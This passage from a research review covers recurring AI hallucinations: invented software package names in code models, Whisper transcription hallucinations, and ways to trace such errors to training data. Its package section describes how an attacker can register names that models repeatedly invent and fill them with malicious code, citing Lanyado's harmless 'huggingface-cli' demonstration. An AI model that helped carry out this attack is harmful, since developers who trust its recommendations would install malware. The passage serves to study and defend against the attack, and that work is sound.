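The score is also a ratio, so it can exaggerate the practical effect. A word whose frequency rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a score of 100 but is still rare. The forecast is still unusually specific, because it identifies a particular word and the theme on which it will wrongly appear before training begins. It also shows that a word can become a common error without being frequent in the whole corpus.

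### Invented names of software packages

Programmers install ready-made software, called packages, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Studies usually count a package name as a hallucination if it is missing from the registry. This definition is narrower than the one used for translation, but it is easy to check.

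In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones.

The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name appeared all ten times for 43% of the prompts, only some of the time for 18%, and never for 39%. A name with a 50% chance of appearing each time would appear ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, and a name with a 90% chance would do so only 35% of the time. For many of these prompts, then, the invented name must have been almost certain to appear, so an unlucky random choice of tokens can't explain the error.

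An attacker can ask a model common programming questions, note which invented package names recur, and register one of them with malicious code. When the model later recommends that name to someone else, they can install the malicious package. Checking that the package exists offers no protection once the attacker has registered it. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes a harmless demonstration by Bar Lanyado. Several models had invented package names, and one that recurred was "huggingface-cli" (the correct name is "huggingface[cli]"). Lanyado registered the invented name, and the package received 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated systems may account for some of them.

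Predicting one model's invented names from another's was harder. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the distinct names came from only one model, even though several models belonged to the same families and presumably had similar training data. Some of this is unavoidable, because a name that occurs only once can come from only one model. But it is still a reason not to treat the corpus as the sole source of an error's wording.

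In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned, about the same share as the commercial models of 2024. All five models had 104 invented names in common. These names make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct inventions but 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363).

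Churilov's counts can also be used to test how well four models predict the fifth. Besides the 104 names that all five models invented, 128 came from exactly four. Leaving out each model in turn gives 5 × 104 + 128 = 648 cases in which the other four all invented a name. The remaining model invented it too in 520 of these, or 80%. The exact name can therefore be predicted well, but only as something the model will write somewhere in about 40,000 answers. The counts can't be used to predict which question will lead to it.

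Whether two models come from the same company is a poor predictor of whether they make the same errors. Of all the package names that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented, only 18% were invented by both, compared with 34% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Model size is also a poor predictor. Haiku, the smaller Claude model, invented packages less often than Sonnet, whereas in 2024 smaller models had tended to do worse than larger ones in the same family.

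Attackers have so far registered few of these names. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, but only one of the 104 was registered in that time, and that package was empty. The registration rate was also about 1% for the names that never became public, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

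Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Adding retrieved information to the prompt reduced this to 11.5%. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, examined coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the suspect names their detector found were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages resembling well-known projects, so a study that counts only names missing from PyPI would overlook them.

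In Rust, another programming language, the kind of mistake a model makes may be easier to predict than the package name it invents. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave 2,794 tasks to 14 models and identified four recurring patterns of confusion. Rust code refers to external packages and to parts of the standard library in similar ways, so a model can easily mistake one for the other. The models invented packages at similar rates, and giving them retrieved information did little to reduce those rates, unlike in the Python study.

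### A list fixed in advance

Finding that some outputs recur is not the same as predicting them. A proper test would fix the predictions first:

1. Give the model many inputs with no usable content, such as silence, empty text or scrambled sentences, and record what it writes.
2. Rank the outputs by frequency and choose how many to keep.
3. Freeze the list.
4. Collect errors on new inputs, using a method that doesn't depend on the list, and calculate what share of them it contains.

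The result is

coverage = (later hallucinations that match the list) / (all later hallucinations)

The published Whisper figures give an estimate of how well this would work. Barański and colleagues collected 121,378 hallucinations and, after removing loops, counted 41,231 different texts. Of these, 1,270 appeared more than once and made up 67% of the hallucinations. The other 39,961 each appeared once.

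The outputs seen once are useful for estimating how many are still to come. By a standard estimate, the probability that the next output is completely new is roughly the share of outputs seen exactly once:

39,961 / 121,378 = 33%

A fixed list of every hallucinated text seen so far would therefore cover about 67% of Whisper's hallucinations on similar recordings. Most of the list consists of the almost 40,000 texts seen only once, which would add at most about two percentage points to that coverage. The same method estimates their total probability as twice the number of texts seen exactly twice, divided by the number of hallucinations. At most 1,270 texts can have appeared exactly twice, so this probability is at most 2 × 1,270 / 121,378, or 2.1%.

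A list of the ten most common outputs alone covers half of all the hallucinations. But this share was measured on the same recordings used to make the list, and coverage varies with the type of recording. In one part of AudioSet, the 30 most common outputs covered only about 31% of the hallucinations, ranging from 20% for natural sounds to 58% for human sounds other than speech.

The top 30 hallucinations also predict Whisper's errors better at some recording lengths than at others. For the 200 recordings that Barański and colleagues cut or extended, they covered about 84% of the hallucinations at one and thirty seconds, but only 47% at ten and twenty. Whisper's output for the original recording was a worse predictor. Whisper wrote the same text for the altered version in only 18% to 31% of the cases where it hallucinated.

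Coverage was lower when the recordings also contained speech. Barański and colleagues added silence or other sounds to recordings of correctly transcribed sentences, then searched the new transcripts for phrases from a filtered list, which left out everyday ones such as "thank you". Listed phrases appeared in 68% of the detected hallucinations when they added silence, but in only 22% when they added other sounds. The list's true coverage may be lower still, because they counted only loops and listed phrases as hallucinations and would have missed any other invented text.

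Zolkepli's results come closer to a test on new recordings. On clips without a detectable voice, the merged phrase list matched 72% of the outputs from turbo, a version with four decoder layers instead of 32, and 54% of those from large-v3. The list came largely from Barański and colleagues' work with large-v3, so it evidently works for a related model too. However, Zolkepli had selected many of the clips because large-v3 made errors on them, and both studies used AudioSet, so some of the test clips may also have been used to build the list.

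A stricter test would exclude every recording used to build the list and compare how well it and an equally long list of common English phrases cover Whisper's errors on other recordings. Both lists would include "Thank you", but only the first would include a subtitle credit. The comparison would show how much of the first list's coverage depends on errors particular to Whisper rather than on phrases that are common in English.

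The same protocol would also suit translation models. Many of the detached translations from one German–English model were repeats, and testing it on scrambled German sentences might reveal such repeated outputs in advance. If it did not, that would suggest that ordinary sentences and nonsense lead to different default outputs.

### From a recurring error back to the corpus

An error can also be evidence about the training data. Whisper produced "subtitles by the amara org community" in 0.46% of the hallucinations that Barański and colleagues collected, or about 560 times. Amara is a website where volunteers subtitle videos. A model is very unlikely to produce this credit without having seen it, so Whisper's training data almost certainly included subtitles from the site. Hallucinations such as "so" and "the" are almost no evidence of where the training data came from, because any English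 transcripts contain those words.

How much an error reveals depends on how much more likely it is with the suspected fault than without it:

strength of the evidence = p(error | fault in the corpus) / p(error | no fault in the corpus)

The Amara credit is very strong evidence that its text was in the corpus. It is weaker evidence that the corpus paired the credit with silence, since a decoder might also produce a familiar credit for other reasons. A loop is even weaker evidence of repeated sources in the corpus, because greedy decoding can also cause loops.

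A plausible explanation for a model's errors can be wrong. Spracklen and colleagues expected many of the Python package names that models invented to belong to real packages that had been removed from PyPI after the models learned about them. But only 133 of the 76,489 invented names (0.17%) matched any of the 12,871 deleted packages they found. Far more of the invented names, 8.7%, belonged to real JavaScript packages. In those cases the model probably learned a correct name from the corpus and used it in the wrong language, so the corpus would not be at fault.

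Even whether an apparent error is an error needs checking. In earlier versions of the study, Churilov counted 26 names as inventions shared by all five models, although they came only from correct import statements. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it. Anyone who had searched the training data for the source of these apparent errors would have found correct code.

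When the training data are public, researchers can look for the words in a prompt that trigger a fabrication and then check the data. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) does this with OLMo 7B and its training data, Dolma. In one example, the prompt describes a successful singer from New York who never watched *The Lion King*, and it gives "El" as the start of the singer's name. The model is more likely to continue with "Elton John", who wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York.

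Their method places groups of words from the prompt in many other random contexts and measures how often the same invention appears. For a group of words s and an invented answer o, the strength of the link is

Ψ = log [p(o in the output | s in the input) / p(o in the output)]

If "Elton John" appears in 1% of answers overall but in 10% of answers to prompts containing "Lion King", the ratio is 10. Testing many contexts helps exclude words that matter only in one sentence. Sun, Gai and colleagues report that the links they found agree with how often the words occur together in Dolma. This makes the corpus a likely source of the error, but proving it would require changing the data and retraining, as Costa-jussà and colleagues did when they removed unbalanced toxic pairs.

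When training data is secret, outsiders can usually carry out only the first half of this method. Zhang, Li and colleagues couldn't count facts in GPT-4o's corpus, so they varied the prompt. When asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When a longer description surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, as in the well-known version of the puzzle. The change fits their account, in which common knowledge overshadows a detail, but it doesn't show how often either version occurs in the corpus.

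It is also unclear why all five models invented the same 104 package names. The companies may have trained on the same tutorials, in which people use informal names for packages. Or the models may have learned the same naming conventions from different texts and extended them in the same way. Churilov can't tell these possibilities apart. A company could begin by searching its own training corpus for the 104 names, because a name that never occurs there can't be a copy.
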